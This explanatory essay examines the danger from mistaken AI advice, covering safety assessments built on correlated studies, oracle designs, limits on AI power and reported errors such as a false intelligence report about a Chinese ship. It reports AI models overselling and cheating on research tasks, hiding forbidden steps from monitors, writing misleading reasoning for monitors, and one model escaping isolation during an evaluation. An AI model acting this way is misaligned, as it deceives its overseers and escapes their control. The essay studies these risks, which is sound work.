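The risk is more than ninety times as high as the independent calculation suggests. It is also higher than the 5% obtained by multiplying a 10% chance of a flaw by a 50% chance of scheming if the flaw exists, because the run of good results is itself evidence of a flaw. Without a flaw, a scheming agent would almost certainly have failed at least one study, so ten reassuring results raise the probability of a flaw from 10% to about 18%.

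The table gives the probability of scheming after different numbers of studies, all of them reassuring.

| Chance of a shared flaw | 3 studies | 10 studies | 100 studies |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 11% | 0.1% | effectively 0% |
| 1% | 12% | 1.1% | 1.0% |
| 10% | 18% | 9.2% | 9.1% |
| 30% | 28% | 23% | 23% |

If there is a 10% chance that the studies share a flaw, ninety more of the same type would lower the risk by about a tenth of a percentage point. Adding one study that is no more powerful than the others but doesn't share the flaw would nearly halve the risk, to 4.8%. A company that wants a reliable assessment should look for different types of evidence rather than repeat the same type of study, even if each new study costs far more than a repetition.

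The example assumes that a flaw hides scheming completely, and a partial flaw would do less damage. Other changes would raise the risk, to about 20% if, for example, a safe agent passed each study only 90% of the time and a scheming agent 45%. Ten passes in a row would then be surprising even for a safe agent, which makes them stronger evidence of a flaw.

Nobody knows the chance of a shared flaw. Some connections between papers are easy to see, such as when two papers use the same technique for looking inside a model. Bowkis and colleagues warn that other connections may link a whole group of papers even though no two of them seem related. Connections can also appear suddenly. For example, if Agent N+1 learned to manipulate its own training, every paper that had ruled this out would become wrong at the same time. A bias shared by all the human reviewers would also connect the papers.

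Bowkis and colleagues point to methods for mapping how pieces of evidence depend on one another, which experts already use in safety cases for other technologies. These methods help with connections that somebody has thought of. An agent could also pick out a few key papers for people to study closely, but the assessment would then depend on the agent's judgement of which papers matter.

### How models behave on research tasks

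Greenblatt's April 2026 account of Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 overselling their work is the most detailed report of the behaviour that Wentworth and Demski feared. In his experience, models were improving at making work look good faster than at making it good, especially where results were hard to check. Some computer-security projects let a model simulate part of an attack while it worked on the rest, and the models sometimes presented a mostly simulated result as a complete success. On certain types of task, he saw Opus 4.6 cheat well over half the time.

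Opus 4.6 wasn't clearly more honest than the older Opus 4.5. It left fewer tasks badly unfinished, but it cheated more, and more brazenly. Greenblatt had moved to harder tasks at about the same time, so the comparison is rough. His instructions and AI reviewers, tailored to particular problems, helped a lot but didn't fully solve any of them.

Greenblatt gave a 70% chance that the behaviour would be greatly reduced within a year, by April 2027, and about a 45% chance that it would almost disappear on tasks like his. He expects the quickest progress on faults that are easy to notice and measure. He thinks the industry is heading for a period in which very capable AI systems do sloppy work and make it look good, but he is more hopeful than Wentworth that some employees will notice and that countermeasures will help.

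*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, a study with the newer Claude Opus 4.8, offers a partial test. Teams of automated researchers looked for ways to train faults such as deception and sycophancy out of small models. After 6.4 hours of searching on average, their best methods beat the best human idea on all seven faults for which people had submitted one. The comparison favored the AI, since the people couldn't revise their ideas and the AI's score was the best of roughly 150 attempts. But for all ten faults studied, the improvements also appeared on a benchmark that the automated researchers had never seen.

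The experimenters had made overselling difficult. Each AI researcher had to describe its method in a short paper before it saw any results, and couldn't change the paper afterwards. One AI monitor read the code for forbidden shortcuts, and another compared it with the paper. A separate program did the scoring. Even so, the experimenters detected cheating in 2.4% of 1,601 runs and excluded those runs. Some AI researchers resubmitted an unchanged method, hoping for a luckier score. Others built training data to imitate the benchmark, or hid a forbidden step from the monitors.

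The 2.4% isn't comparable with Greenblatt's figures, because the tasks were different and it includes only the cheating that the monitors caught. The study also doesn't test the hard-to-supervise work that concerns Bowkis and colleagues, because people had already chosen the benchmarks and judged that they measured something worthwhile. The choice of benchmarks mattered, since methods that the AI researchers tuned to a single benchmark didn't generalise. The study shows that AI can already do useful alignment research once someone has settled the fuzzy questions, but it doesn't test how well AI would settle those questions itself.

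### The case for handing research over

Joshua Clymer, an AI safety researcher, argues that AI could do good research even on questions its developers can't answer. In *Training AI to do alignment research we don't already know how to do* (2025), he responds to what he calls the "garbage-in, garbage-out" objection, that an AI trained by people who don't understand alignment will only repeat their confusion. He proposes grading how an AI investigates instead of whether its conclusions seem right.

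Graders would score, for example, whether the AI changes its view when it meets new evidence and whether it identifies the important uncertainties. They would use questions on which they have no strong opinions, such as how student loan policies affect university enrolment. A developer would train several agents in slightly different ways and ask all of them its hardest questions, including whether to deploy a model. The agents would do the equivalent of many months of research and debate before giving a combined answer.

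Clymer would test the method before relying on it. A developer could leave everything written after 2020 out of an AI's training data, then see whether the AI made superhuman forecasts about later events and rediscovered the main results of those years. Clymer thinks a developer should defer to the AI if it reaches better conclusions than people otherwise would, even if it isn't perfect.

The plan also requires that the agents start out mostly trying to do their job, as human employees do, and stay that way as their work grows too complex for people to grade. Clymer suggests that agents could watch one another for signs of drift. He admits that an AI that really sought approval might appear to seek the truth throughout training and stop later, and that developers would need further research to rule this out. Commenters on the proposal doubted that agents that merely look well behaved in training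 would keep one another from drifting. One also noted that an AI might tell original research apart from work that people already know how to assess. Preventing this would mean restricting its knowledge so much that it might become a poor researcher.

Because the agents would differ only slightly in training, their errors could also be correlated, so their combined answer might be little more reliable than one agent's answer.

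Carlsmith's more limited goal is AI that safely does every part of alignment research at least as well as the best human experts. This is less than a full handover, because people could still supervise the work and step in when they saw a problem. Carlsmith thinks such an AI would be easier to build than an aligned superintelligence and would greatly help people build one.

His plan depends on some alignment research being easier to judge than the rest. Some alignment research aims to improve a number, such as how often a model cheats. Some resembles ordinary science, in which experiments can count against a hypothesis. The rest is conceptual, like philosophy or long-range forecasting, and people can evaluate it only by thinking and arguing. People have a good record of judging experimental science and a much weaker one of judging conceptual work.

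Carlsmith would therefore automate the experimental research first and use it to develop better ways of judging the conceptual part. For example, AI researchers could train a model on easy physics problems and see whether it does well on harder ones that people can still grade. This would give some evidence about how it would do on problems too hard for people to grade. They could also plant subtle mistakes in philosophical arguments and test which forms of assistance help people detect them.

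Carlsmith thinks that automating alignment research requires adequate ways to evaluate the research, a solution to scheming, and enough time, data, computing power and staff. He thinks developers have a real chance of meeting these requirements, partly because anyone who wants to automate biology or business strategy faces similar evaluation problems and has money to spend on them. But he warns that the solutions may come too late, and that mistakes in safety research do more harm. A company can try again after a failed training run, but it may not get the chance after relying on a flawed safety case.

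Bowkis and colleagues are less hopeful about two parts of this plan. One is generalisation, or whether skill on tasks people can grade will carry over to tasks they can't. Suppose researchers want an agent that can design an experiment to reveal whether a model is honest, so they train it to predict the results of existing honesty tests. If those tests don't measure honesty, the agent may become excellent at predicting their results but no better at designing the experiment. Nobody could measure this failure directly without being able to grade the agent's experiment designs. Carlsmith's physics example has the same limitation. Success at the second level is evidence about the third, but it can't show whether performance changes at the point where people lose the ability to check it.

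The other is scalable oversight, using AI to help people judge work they couldn't judge alone. The usual approach divides a hard question into easier ones, or has AI systems debate it. This helps if each part is easier to judge than the whole, but experts will still disagree about some parts, such as how far an experiment on a specially built model applies to Agent N+1. Existing methods for combining the answers mostly assume that the conclusion follows by simple logic once the parts are right. But an overall safety assessment combines probabilities that depend on one another, the step that went wrong in the ten-study example. Bowkis and colleagues know of no existing method that handles this satisfactorily.

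The two sides agree on more than the titles of their papers suggest. Carlsmith accepts that a safety case is partly conceptual because someone has to combine diverse evidence into one estimate of risk. He is cautiously optimistic that people can do this for the first expert-level AI researchers without major conceptual advances. Bowkis and colleagues think undetected errors are especially likely when combining the evidence. Both sides propose similar tests, in which non-experts use AI to tackle research questions whose answers are known but were not in the AI's training data.

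Good results on such tests would support Clymer's case for preferring the AI's judgement to people's, but they wouldn't by themselves make it safe to release a system. If people alone would wrongly approve one dangerous system in five and the AI one in ten, the AI would be the better judge, but relying on it could still be reckless. The company could also decline to build the system. Carlsmith thinks automated research would be valuable even if it never solved alignment, because it could produce evidence of danger that gives people a reason to hold back. Finding such evidence requires less trust in the AI than showing that a system is safe, because people can repeat an experiment that catches a model deceiving its testers, while no experiment can show that a model never will.

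## What limits on AI power do and do not prevent

Most of the safeguards that AI companies have built around their strongest models restrict what a model can do. It is less obvious that these safeguards reduce the danger from an answer that people choose to act on. That depends on which of the five links between a question and an irreversible disaster, if any, each safeguard could break.

### Five common restrictions

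**Confinement** cuts a model off from networks, files and tools. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 18, 2026) lists it among the company's main safeguards during research. According to the Japanese news report *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (日本時事新聞, 2026), OpenAI trains its frontier models without an internet connection, behind three layers of isolation.

If a model's only output is a report, confining it doesn't block any of the steps from a wrong answer to a catastrophe, but it does keep people involved in those steps. An agent with access to the power grid could install a faulty controller itself, and nobody would get the chance to reject its mistake. But isolation may also make wrong answers more common, because a model that can't look anything up has to rely on what it learned in training.

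Resource caps can also make errors more likely if they leave a model with too little computing power to check its work. A cap on how much the model produces is more useful. If it writes five reports a week instead of fifty, its reviewers have ten times as long for each one, so they are less likely to accept a wrong answer.

Shutdown has become much faster. OpenAI's *Control Room* (November 2026) describes a system that covers every job in which the company's researchers run a model. It stops the model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene, and also if the system itself goes down.

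Suppose a model reports on Monday that a new AI system is safe, and managers approve the report on Wednesday. On Friday, someone discovers that the model has been misreading test results. Staff can stop the model in 35 seconds, but the report is still in the managers' files. Other teams may have copied its conclusion into their own plans, and somebody has to find those plans and reopen each decision. The halt system could interrupt some training runs that the report had justified, if someone noticed the link, but it couldn't reopen control rooms that a grid operator had closed on an AI's advice.

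Shutting down an AI advisor prevents future wrong answers but does not correct those it has already given. Shutdown therefore helps a lot when an institution asks for new advice every day, but very little when it asked once and has already acted on the answer.

**Tests for scheming** look for a hidden objective, so they can catch a wrong answer only if the model gave it deliberately. An advisor that makes honest errors should pass, and its reviewers may then trust it too much. Monitoring a model's written reasoning can work somewhat better because it may reveal overselling. 日本時事新聞 reports that OpenAI considers a model easier to monitor if it writes down its intention to cheat. A model that has skipped half an experiment might write that down too, but one that mistakenly treats ten test results as independent doesn't intend to cheat, so its reasoning would contain no such intention.

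**Internal-only use**, in which a company keeps a model for its own staff, reduces the number of institutions that could make the same mistake together. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, reported for Axios on November 24 that people at both companies were debating whether to restrict future frontier models this way. More than two dozen sources described the debates, and their main worry was that people might be unable to contain or control the models.

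A model used internally can still advise its company on how to build the next one, where a wrong answer could do the most damage. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe." 日本時事新聞 reports that OpenAI staff use a model for real work before its public release, and that at that stage it can reach the internet, the company's source code and its internal messages.

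Formal rules only partly cover the use of AI models in safety assessments. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* applies its process for assessing the gravest risks to models the company has released. It covers internal models only in some cases, for risks that arise when a model evades oversight, and an honest mistake in a safety assessment is not such a risk.

A company can also publish a model's answers while keeping the model to itself. Mills notes that an Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased version of Claude to present a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a problem that had been open for more than 150 years. Other mathematicians can check a proof without access to the model. Its advice on a fuzzy question would be much harder to check, and without access they couldn't rephrase the question and ask the model again.

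### Restrictions that do more

Five other restrictions have a better chance of breaking the chain.

One limit on AI power is a ban on delegating certain decisions to AI. Like confinement, it guarantees that a person decides whether to act on the AI's answer, even where the AI already has the access it would need to act itself. How much this helps depends on the person. Someone with two minutes to decide and no information except the advisor's can comply with the ban by approving whatever the advisor recommends.

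Slower deployment gives people more time to discover an error while they can still go back. In the invented grid case, suppose each winter has a 10% chance of an ice storm severe enough to expose the error. Keeping the old control rooms open for two more winters would give a 19% chance that such a storm comes while the operators can still take over. Keeping them open for ten would raise that to 65%. Delay therefore offers little protection against errors that only rare events expose, unless it is very long or somebody uses the time to run a realistic trial.

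A company can also make each further step depend on evidence. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, proposes requiring developers to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning. OpenAI considers full safety cases a goal and acknowledges that it will be hard to make them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power. Such a requirement gives people a chance to notice a mistake, but if an AI advisor supplies the evidence or writes the documentation, the documentation itself could contain the mistake.

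Capability limits restrict how powerful an AI system developers may build. Mills reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has publicly backed a proposal by the company's chief scientist for industry-wide limits. Such limits help most against errors in safety assessments, because a company that wrongly approves a fairly weak system can probably recover. Their effect on the advisor itself is less clear, since a weaker advisor's mistakes may be easier to catch, but it will also make more of them, and the people who act on its advice can supply whatever competence it lacks. A capability limit would not have prevented the invented blackout, which required only an ordinary model and a miscount.

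The most dependable restrictions protect critical systems against mistaken orders from anyone. A protective relay disconnects an overloaded power line no matter who overloaded it or why. If a regulator had forbidden the grid operators to switch every country to the new controller at once, the blackout would have been smaller, even though everyone believed the report. These protections must be hard to remove, because an institution that trusts bad advice may decide it no longer needs them.

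Some limits on AI power therefore do help against bad advice, but confinement, shutdown and tests for scheming do almost nothing once people have accepted an answer. The restrictions that work best limit what an institution can do with an answer and how fast it can act. They can prevent a disaster even when nobody has noticed the error. Some of them are only partly limits on AI, since they restrict people just as much.

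### Designing a safer oracle

An oracle is under the strictest form of confinement, because it can affect the world only through its answers. *Thinking inside the box*, by Stuart Armstrong, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom, examines physical restrictions on an oracle, limits on what it learns and says, and attempts to shape its goals. The paper concludes that an oracle might be safer than an AI that is free to act, but could still be dangerous. A very capable oracle might bribe or blackmail its keepers, pretend to be benevolent, or give answers whose effects eventually led to its release.

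*Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) proposed two designs to deal with such manipulation. It assumed a worst case in which the oracle is arbitrarily intelligent, at least one possible answer would lead to its escape, and escaping would earn it the highest reward.

Their counterfactual oracle is off before anyone reads its answer, and it normally receives no reward at all. Occasionally, at random, an "erasure" takes place. People then never see the answer, and an automatic system waits for the real outcome and scores the oracle on its accuracy. The oracle can't gain anything by manipulating its readers, because it earns a reward only when it has none. In symbols:

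reward = I × S(F, o)

Here F is the quantity people want to know, such as a share price in three months, and o is the oracle's answer. I is 1 if there is an erasure and 0 otherwise. S is a score that is highest on average when the answer equals the expected value of F, and one example is −(F − o)². The oracle therefore does best with the answer

o = E(F | erasure)

which is the expected value of F in a world where nobody reads the forecast.

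This design clearly separates the danger of manipulation from the danger of error. Every use of the oracle includes a shutdown, but people read the answer afterwards and can act on it for years. The oracle also has every incentive to answer correctly, but it may still be unable to.

The scoring is hard to arrange for the decisions that matter most. Armstrong and O'Rourke point out that asking whether a medical treatment will work is useful only if somebody tests the treatment when an erasure occurs. Similarly, to score a forecast of whether a new AI system would be safe to release, a company would have to release the system without having read the forecast. No sensible company would do that, so the oracle would have to learn from safer questions and might not be reliable on the dangerous one.

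A low-bandwidth oracle can choose only from a short list of answers that its keepers consider safe, such as "yes" and "no". This makes it hard for the oracle to talk anyone into letting it escape, but it doesn't prevent the oracle from wrongly answering "yes" when asked whether a grid controller is safe. A one-word answer also gives reviewers no reasoning to check.

Combining several such oracles' answers into a longer one is risky, because two five-bit answers may each be harmless while the ten-bit message they form is dangerous. Armstrong and O'Rourke therefore recommend questions that people can divide into parts and verify one part at a time.

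They also suggest a way to score an oracle on a question with no obvious right answer, such as which research project to fund. The funder could support the project the oracle picks and another chosen at random, then reward the oracle according to how much better its choice turned out. This comparison would also help against honest error, because a bad advisor's choices would do no better than the random ones. The method requires projects whose failure the funder can accept.

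### Forecasts that make themselves come true

An oracle can do harm without trying to escape if its answers change the events they describe. Suppose officials ask an oracle whether there will be a run on a bank, in which many depositors withdraw their money at once because they fear the bank will fail. If the oracle publicly predicts a run, frightened depositors make one 95% likely, whereas if it publicly predicts no run, the chance is 10%.

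| Announcement | Chance of a run | Chance that the announcement is right |
|---|---|---|
| Run | 95% | 95% |
| Calm | 10% | 90% |

If the oracle is rewarded only for accuracy, it does best by announcing the run. The announcement raises its accuracy by five percentage points and the chance of a run by 85 points.

Asking the oracle for a probability instead of a yes or no doesn't solve the problem. A forecast of 95% would be perfectly calibrated if it led to a run 95% of the time, and so would a forecast of 10% that left the chance at 10%. The average squared error is 0.0475 for the first and 0.09 for the second, so the forecast that makes a run likely also gets the better score. An official who judged the oracle by its record would find nothing wrong with it. Strictly speaking, the case falls outside the five links, because the harmful answer turns out to be correct.

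People who ask about future risks usually want to prevent them. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) describes the ideal answer as a self-negating prophecy, one that leads people to prevent what it predicts. For example, if an oracle warns of a bank run, the central bank can lend the bank enough cash to prevent it. The warning would be useful, but an oracle rewarded only for accuracy would score lower for giving it, because the predicted run never happened.

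Armstrong and O'Rourke consider questions of this type the worst for a low-bandwidth oracle, because the oracle can make an unlikely outcome likely just by naming it. They suggest asking questions whose best answer is the same whether or not anyone hears it. The bank question fails this test because "calm" is the better forecast if nobody hears the answer, while "run" is the better forecast if depositors hear it.

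The counterfactual oracle avoids the trap by forecasting what would happen if nobody read its answer, but the forecast may be wrong once people do read it. Armstrong and O'Rourke showed this by training a small neural network to forecast the profits of 26 invented companies. When people saw a forecast, the company's profit was 70% of what it would otherwise have been, plus 60% of the forecast. A company that would have earned 6 therefore earned 7.8 if the oracle forecast 6. During training, the error fell to zero only for forecasts that nobody read.

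For the same company, an oracle rewarded on forecasts that people read could announce 10.5 and be exactly right, since 70% of 6 plus 60% of 10.5 is 10.5. The forecast would be right because it moved the market. The counterfactual oracle's forecasts are always too low in this example, but anyone who knows the rule can correct them. In a real market nobody knows the rule, so the correction would be a guess.

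It isn't clear how often this incentive would arise in practice. It requires training that rewards an oracle for outcomes its own answers have influenced. A model that learns only from old records, which its forecasts couldn't have affected, lacks this incentive, though its forecasts might still start a bank run by accident. Scientist AI, a proposed system that predicts and explains without pursuing goals, is designed to avoid the incentive.

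### Which danger deserves more attention?

Someone can accept that bad advice is dangerous and still think power-seeking deserves most of the attention. The main reason is that a system seeking power may resist correction, and even try to prevent its own shutdown, which a mistaken report can't do.

Whether AI causes more disasters by seeking power or by giving bad advice depends on how often each problem starts and how often people fail to correct it in time. Suppose, for illustration, that people fail to stop half of all serious AI attempts to gain power but fail to correct only one in 100 serious errors in advice. To cause as many disasters of the same size, such errors would have to occur 50 times as often as attempts to gain power. They might, because any important question people ask an AI advisor could lead to a serious error.

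The philosopher David Thorstad doubts that AI agents are as likely to attempt to gain catastrophic power as many people assume. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad, 2026) examines the idea that AI agents with very different goals will tend to seek power because it is useful for almost any goal. Thorstad accepts that power is useful but argues that two further steps need support. An agent may have other goals that count against seizing power, just as most people could use more money but wouldn't rob a bank. And an agent that seeks some power may seek far less than it would need to disempower humanity permanently.

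Thorstad's main target is a 2021 theorem by Alexander Turner and colleagues. Roughly, they consider all the ways of shuffling rewards among the states an agent could reach, and count how often each action leads to the highest reward. Shutdown leads to a single permanent state, whereas staying on keeps more states available. If shutdown is one of four possible final states, it has the highest reward in only a quarter of the shuffles. Turner and colleagues infer that such agents would tend to avoid shutdown, and conjecture that they would also accumulate resources at others' expense.

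In reply, Thorstad imagines replacing the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large collection of harmless states, such as counting sheep, that an agent can never leave. If Dreamland has twelve states and three lie outside it, the best state is in Dreamland in 80% of the shuffles. By the theorem's logic, developers could make most agents harmless by offering them Dreamland. If that seems absurd, counting states is a poor guide to what an agent will do. Thorstad adds that training doesn't assign values at random, so getting a safe agent needn't be a matter of luck.

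This is a strong objection to using the theorem as a forecast, but Thorstad's evidence about actual models is weaker. GPT-4o said no when asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up the search for a cancer cure, and it gave sensible moral reasons. But GPT-4o is long out of date, and a model may give the right answer in conversation and still behave differently while working on a task.

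More recent events support the other side. 日本時事新聞 reports that in July 2026 an OpenAI research model got past its isolation during a security evaluation and broke into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face. Mills's sources describe advanced models that conceal their reasoning or write a misleading version of it for monitors. Such behaviour shows that models can take access nobody gave them and make themselves harder to correct. It is still far from evidence that a model would permanently disempower humanity, the step Thorstad finds least supported.

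Thorstad doesn't discuss AI advisors or estimate how likely a takeover is. He concludes that the leading arguments for takeover risk are too weak for the policy attention they have received. If that is right, error makes up a larger share of the total danger, though error itself is no more dangerous.

Thorstad's argument makes mistaken strategic and scientific advice relatively more important, but it lowers the danger from mistaken safety assessments along with the danger from power-seeking. In Wentworth's scenario, a wrong answer about alignment is disastrous because the laboratory uses it to build a superintelligence that nobody can control. If such a system were unlikely to seek power, a mistake about its safety would probably do less harm. People who consider power-seeking the greatest threat therefore have a strong reason to worry about honest errors in safety assessments, since a single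 one could let a power-seeking system pass as safe.

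## Reported cases of wrong advice in government and science

In spring 2026, during the war with Iran, the US military prepared to board a Chinese ship because of a false intelligence report that an analyst had written with a chatbot's help. This is probably the clearest public example so far of bad advice from an AI system leading a military to begin an operation.

### The Chinese ship

Lillis and Cohen (2026), in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*, first reported the episode for CNN on September 18, citing four unnamed people familiar with it. Schuler (2026), in *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports*, describes the sequence of events. An analyst at Special Operations Command had intelligence about a Chinese ship's cargo list and asked a chatbot about it. The chatbot combined public information with signals intelligence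 (secretly intercepted communications and other electronic signals) and wrongly identified the cargo as components for a nuclear weapons programme. The analyst then used AI again to turn the findings into a standard intelligence report, which circulated within the military.

Commanders began preparing to intercept the ship. Two of the four sources said that armed personnel were getting ready to board, according to CNN text quoted in Slashdot's *Fake AI Intelligence Almost Made the US Military Start a War* (2026). One of those two and another person said that military planes were already in the air. Just before the operation was due to start, officials looked more closely at the report and found that AI had helped produce it and that the chatbot had misidentified the cargo. They called the operation off.

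The first three of the five steps from a question to an irreversible disaster had already happened, and the fourth was under way. The second use of AI may have mattered as much as the first. Officers might have doubted a chatbot's answer on a screen, but they were used to relying on finished intelligence reports, and this one looked like any other.

Officials found the mistake as soon as they examined the underlying intelligence, a check they could have made from the start. But CNN's sources said that different parts of the government use different AI tools and have no single standard for verifying the results (Ornedo, 2026, *Pentagon Pete's AI Strategy Almost Started War With China*). The Pentagon was also short of people to write or enforce such a standard. The office it had chosen in 2022 to oversee the responsible use of AI had filled only three of its ten authorised posts by February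 2026 (Oliverio, 2026, *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions*). Even a fully staffed office might have missed a single analyst's report.

CNN could not determine what the ship was really carrying. Ynet's *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship* (2026) adds that it was unclear whether the chatbot was a commercial product or one built for the government. It is also unclear why officials looked again. The safeguards worked, though narrowly, if every boarding gets such a review, but a similar error could easily get through next time if this review happened only because one officer was suspicious.

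One source said the report "almost started a war", which is a judgement about how China would have reacted. An earlier mistake gives some reason to doubt that judgement. In 1993 US intelligence wrongly concluded that another Chinese ship, the *Yinhe*, was taking ingredients for chemical weapons to Iran. The ship was stuck at sea for weeks before an inspection in Saudi Arabia found none of the chemicals. China protested angrily, but nobody fired a shot. An armed boarding during a war would have been more dangerous, though it is hard to say how much more.

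### The official response

The US government has not publicly confirmed or denied the story. A Defense Department official told Ornedo that the department does not comment on specific intelligence reports or alleged operational planning. Central Command, which commands US forces in the Middle East, did not immediately reply to questions, according to The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026).

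Senators Mark Warner, Jack Reed and Chris Coons asked the defence secretary and the director of national intelligence to give inspectors general, the government's internal investigators, unrestricted access to the case. IANS's *Senators seek probe of US military AI failures* (2026) points out that the senators' material did not independently establish what had happened. In late October two House Democrats, Jamie Raskin and Robert Garcia, cited the incident in a letter to President Trump and asked for a closed-door briefing by November 11. Wilkinson (2026), in *Trump’s AI use to inform military operations questioned by House duo*, reports that the two representatives thought the near miss "could have easily precipitated a war with China".

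These letters add little evidence, because they too rely on press reports. The many news stories about the incident also add little, because they all go back to CNN's four sources, who may have heard about it from the same colleagues. Retelling has also made the story sound better supported. CNN attributed the remark about almost starting a war to one person, but *False AI-generated US intelligence highlights urgent need for China-US cooperation* (Feng, 2026), an article in China's state-run *Global Times*, attributes it to CNN's "sources". The incident probably happened much as CNN described it, since four people told reporters about it and the Pentagon did not dispute it, but an inspector general's report would be far better evidence.

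### A missile strike with a disputed cause

Both letters also mention a US missile that hit an elementary school in Minab, Iran, in late February 2026 and killed more than 100 children. It is harder to tell what AI contributed in this case.

Critics quickly blamed AI. In March, *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) reported that former military officials and people familiar with the bombing campaign blamed humans. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, drawing on the *Los Angeles Times*, reports that investigators found two main failures: someone had missed an analyst's note that the site was a school, and the military's computer systems did not share information with one another. But the senators' letter cited reports that an AI targeting platform had relied on outdated map data.

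These accounts may all be partly right. If people fail to update a map, an AI system that selects targets from it will repeat their mistake, and a better system might too. In that case, the failure began with the information the advisor received. Here too, someone could have caught the error, because an analyst had already recorded the relevant fact.

### False citations in official reports

Most documented errors in AI-assisted government advice are much less serious than a catastrophe. *Deloitte allegedly cited AI-generated research in a million-dollar report* (Paoli, 2025) describes two reports by the consulting firm Deloitte.

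In May 2025, the Canadian province of Newfoundland and Labrador released a 526-page health workforce plan, for which it had paid Deloitte nearly $1.6 million. In November a local news outlet, the *Independent*, found that the plan cited papers that did not exist and credited real researchers with work they had never done. One of them, Gail Tomblin Murphy, had worked with only three of the six people listed as her co-authors on one paper. Deloitte said it had used AI only to support a small number of citations, and that correcting them did not affect the findings.

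The second report, on the welfare system, cost the Australian government about $290,000. A researcher noticed that it cited nonexistent papers and included an invented quotation from a court judgment. Deloitte disclosed in a revised version that it had used an OpenAI model, said again that the findings were unaffected, and repaid part of the fee.

In May 2025 the news outlet NOTUS found that a US government report on children's health cited several studies that did not seem to exist. *Fake citations, nonexistent studies* (Bhattacharya, 2026) lists five cases in which AI errors had embarrassed governments by June 2026.

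These errors were easy to find because a citation names a specific paper, journal and authors, so anyone can search for the paper or ask the authors about it. This takes minutes and requires no knowledge of nursing or welfare law. Yet the Canadian report was public for about six months before the *Independent* published its findings. The firm and its client failed by accepting the citations, evidently without checking them thoroughly.

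Neither case is known to have led to a harmful decision, but Deloitte's defence doesn't fully settle whether the advice was sound. According to the *Independent*, the Canadian report used made-up papers to draw conclusions in its cost-effectiveness analyses. If those conclusions had no other support, replacing the citations would not make them right. A model might also cite a real paper but misreport its results, and searching for the title would not reveal the error.

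### The same failures without AI

None of these cases shows AI advice causing a catastrophe. Two older cases show how far an error by human experts can get.

In one case, the Castle Bravo test yielded about two and a half times the 6 megatons that the bomb's designers had thought most likely. The bomb's fuel contained two forms of lithium. About 40% was lithium-6, which produces tritium when a neutron hits it. Tritium is a form of hydrogen that fuses easily and so adds to the explosion. The designers treated the other 60%, lithium-7, as almost inert. But the very fast neutrons in a hydrogen bomb also break lithium-7 apart, which produces more tritium and leaves a neutron that can cause further reactions. The extra fusion also released neutrons that split more of the uranium around the fuel.

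The first failure was in the answer itself, and rechecking the calculations would not have revealed it. In *Dark Sun* (1995), the historian Richard Rhodes explains that physicists at Los Alamos had measured how lithium reacts, but their technique missed the reaction in lithium-7. A different laboratory measurement could have revealed it, if anyone had thought to make one. The mistake was systematic and also affected Romeo, the next bomb in the series, which contained an even larger share of lithium-7 and yielded 11 megatons against an original prediction of 4.

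The test's planners acted on the wrong number, but the physicists' error was not the only cause of the harm. The planners went ahead although the winds had become less favourable. The fallout reached a Japanese fishing boat outside the danger zone they had announced, and a much larger zone would have protected its crew even if nobody had discovered the mistake about lithium.

The US intelligence estimate of October 2002 concluded that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons and was rebuilding its nuclear weapons programme. After the invasion in March 2003, investigators found no stockpiles and no active nuclear programme. The war and the violence that followed killed well over 100,000 people.

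A Senate committee concluded in 2004 that most of the main judgements in the 2002 US intelligence estimate on Iraq's weapons overstated the evidence or lacked support. Analysts shared an assumption that Iraq was hiding weapons and interpreted ambiguous evidence to fit it. They also built new judgements on older ones without carrying forward the doubts about them. Some of the evidence was far less independent than it looked. The claim that Iraq had mobile biological weapons laboratories depended mainly on one defector, code-named Curveball, who was talking to German intelligence and later admitted making the story up. US agencies circulated almost 100 reports based on what he said.

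As with the ten studies in the safety assessment, a hundred reports could provide little more evidence than one. The error in this case came from a person, and American analysts could have asked to question him directly, though German intelligence controlled access to him.

Some of the other checks worked. The CIA considered Iraq's aluminium tubes parts for enriching uranium, but specialists at the Department of Energy thought they were probably meant for rockets. The State Department's intelligence bureau also doubted the nuclear conclusion, and the estimate recorded both objections. United Nations inspectors returned to Iraq in November 2002, carried out hundreds of inspections and found no weapons stockpiles. American leaders took this as a sign that Iraq was good at hiding them.

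Both the wrong answer and its acceptance were therefore failures. A correct estimate might not have prevented the war, because the administration had been moving towards an invasion before the agencies wrote theirs. A check can stop a disaster only if the people in charge are willing to change their decision in response.

### Errors that AI has helped to catch

AI advice also sometimes corrects human mistakes. In 2023 the American television programme *Today* reported on a boy who had seen 17 doctors in three years about chronic pain. His mother typed the notes from his scan into ChatGPT, which suggested tethered cord syndrome, a condition in which tissue restricts the movement of the spinal cord. A neurosurgeon examined the scan and agreed.

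A 2024 study of flame retardants in black plastic kitchenware miscalculated the safe daily limit by multiplying 7,000 by 60 and getting 42,000 instead of 420,000. This made people's estimated exposure look ten times closer to the limit than it was. The chemist Joe Schwarcz noticed the error. Someone later gave the paper to OpenAI's o1 model and asked it to check the mathematics, and it found the same error. This is weaker evidence than the medical case, because the person asking already knew the paper contained an error.

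In both cases people could confirm what the AI said without trusting it. Such advice is valuable even from an unreliable advisor, as long as false alarms don't take up too much of the experts' time.

Comparable successes in government are harder to find, perhaps because an avoided mistake gives investigators nothing to examine. They might occur in cases like the strike on the school, where people missed an analyst's note that a system reading every note might have caught. The Decoder says AI is supposed to close the gaps that investigators found there.

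### What cases can and cannot establish

The ship incident is good but not conclusive evidence that a chatbot's mistake can lead to the brink of military action. It did not require an AI system that sought power or had access to a weapon. The human cases show that wrong expert advice can contribute to irreversible harm. No publicly known error by an AI advisor has yet led to a catastrophe, so the claim that one could is a plausible inference from these two kinds of evidence.

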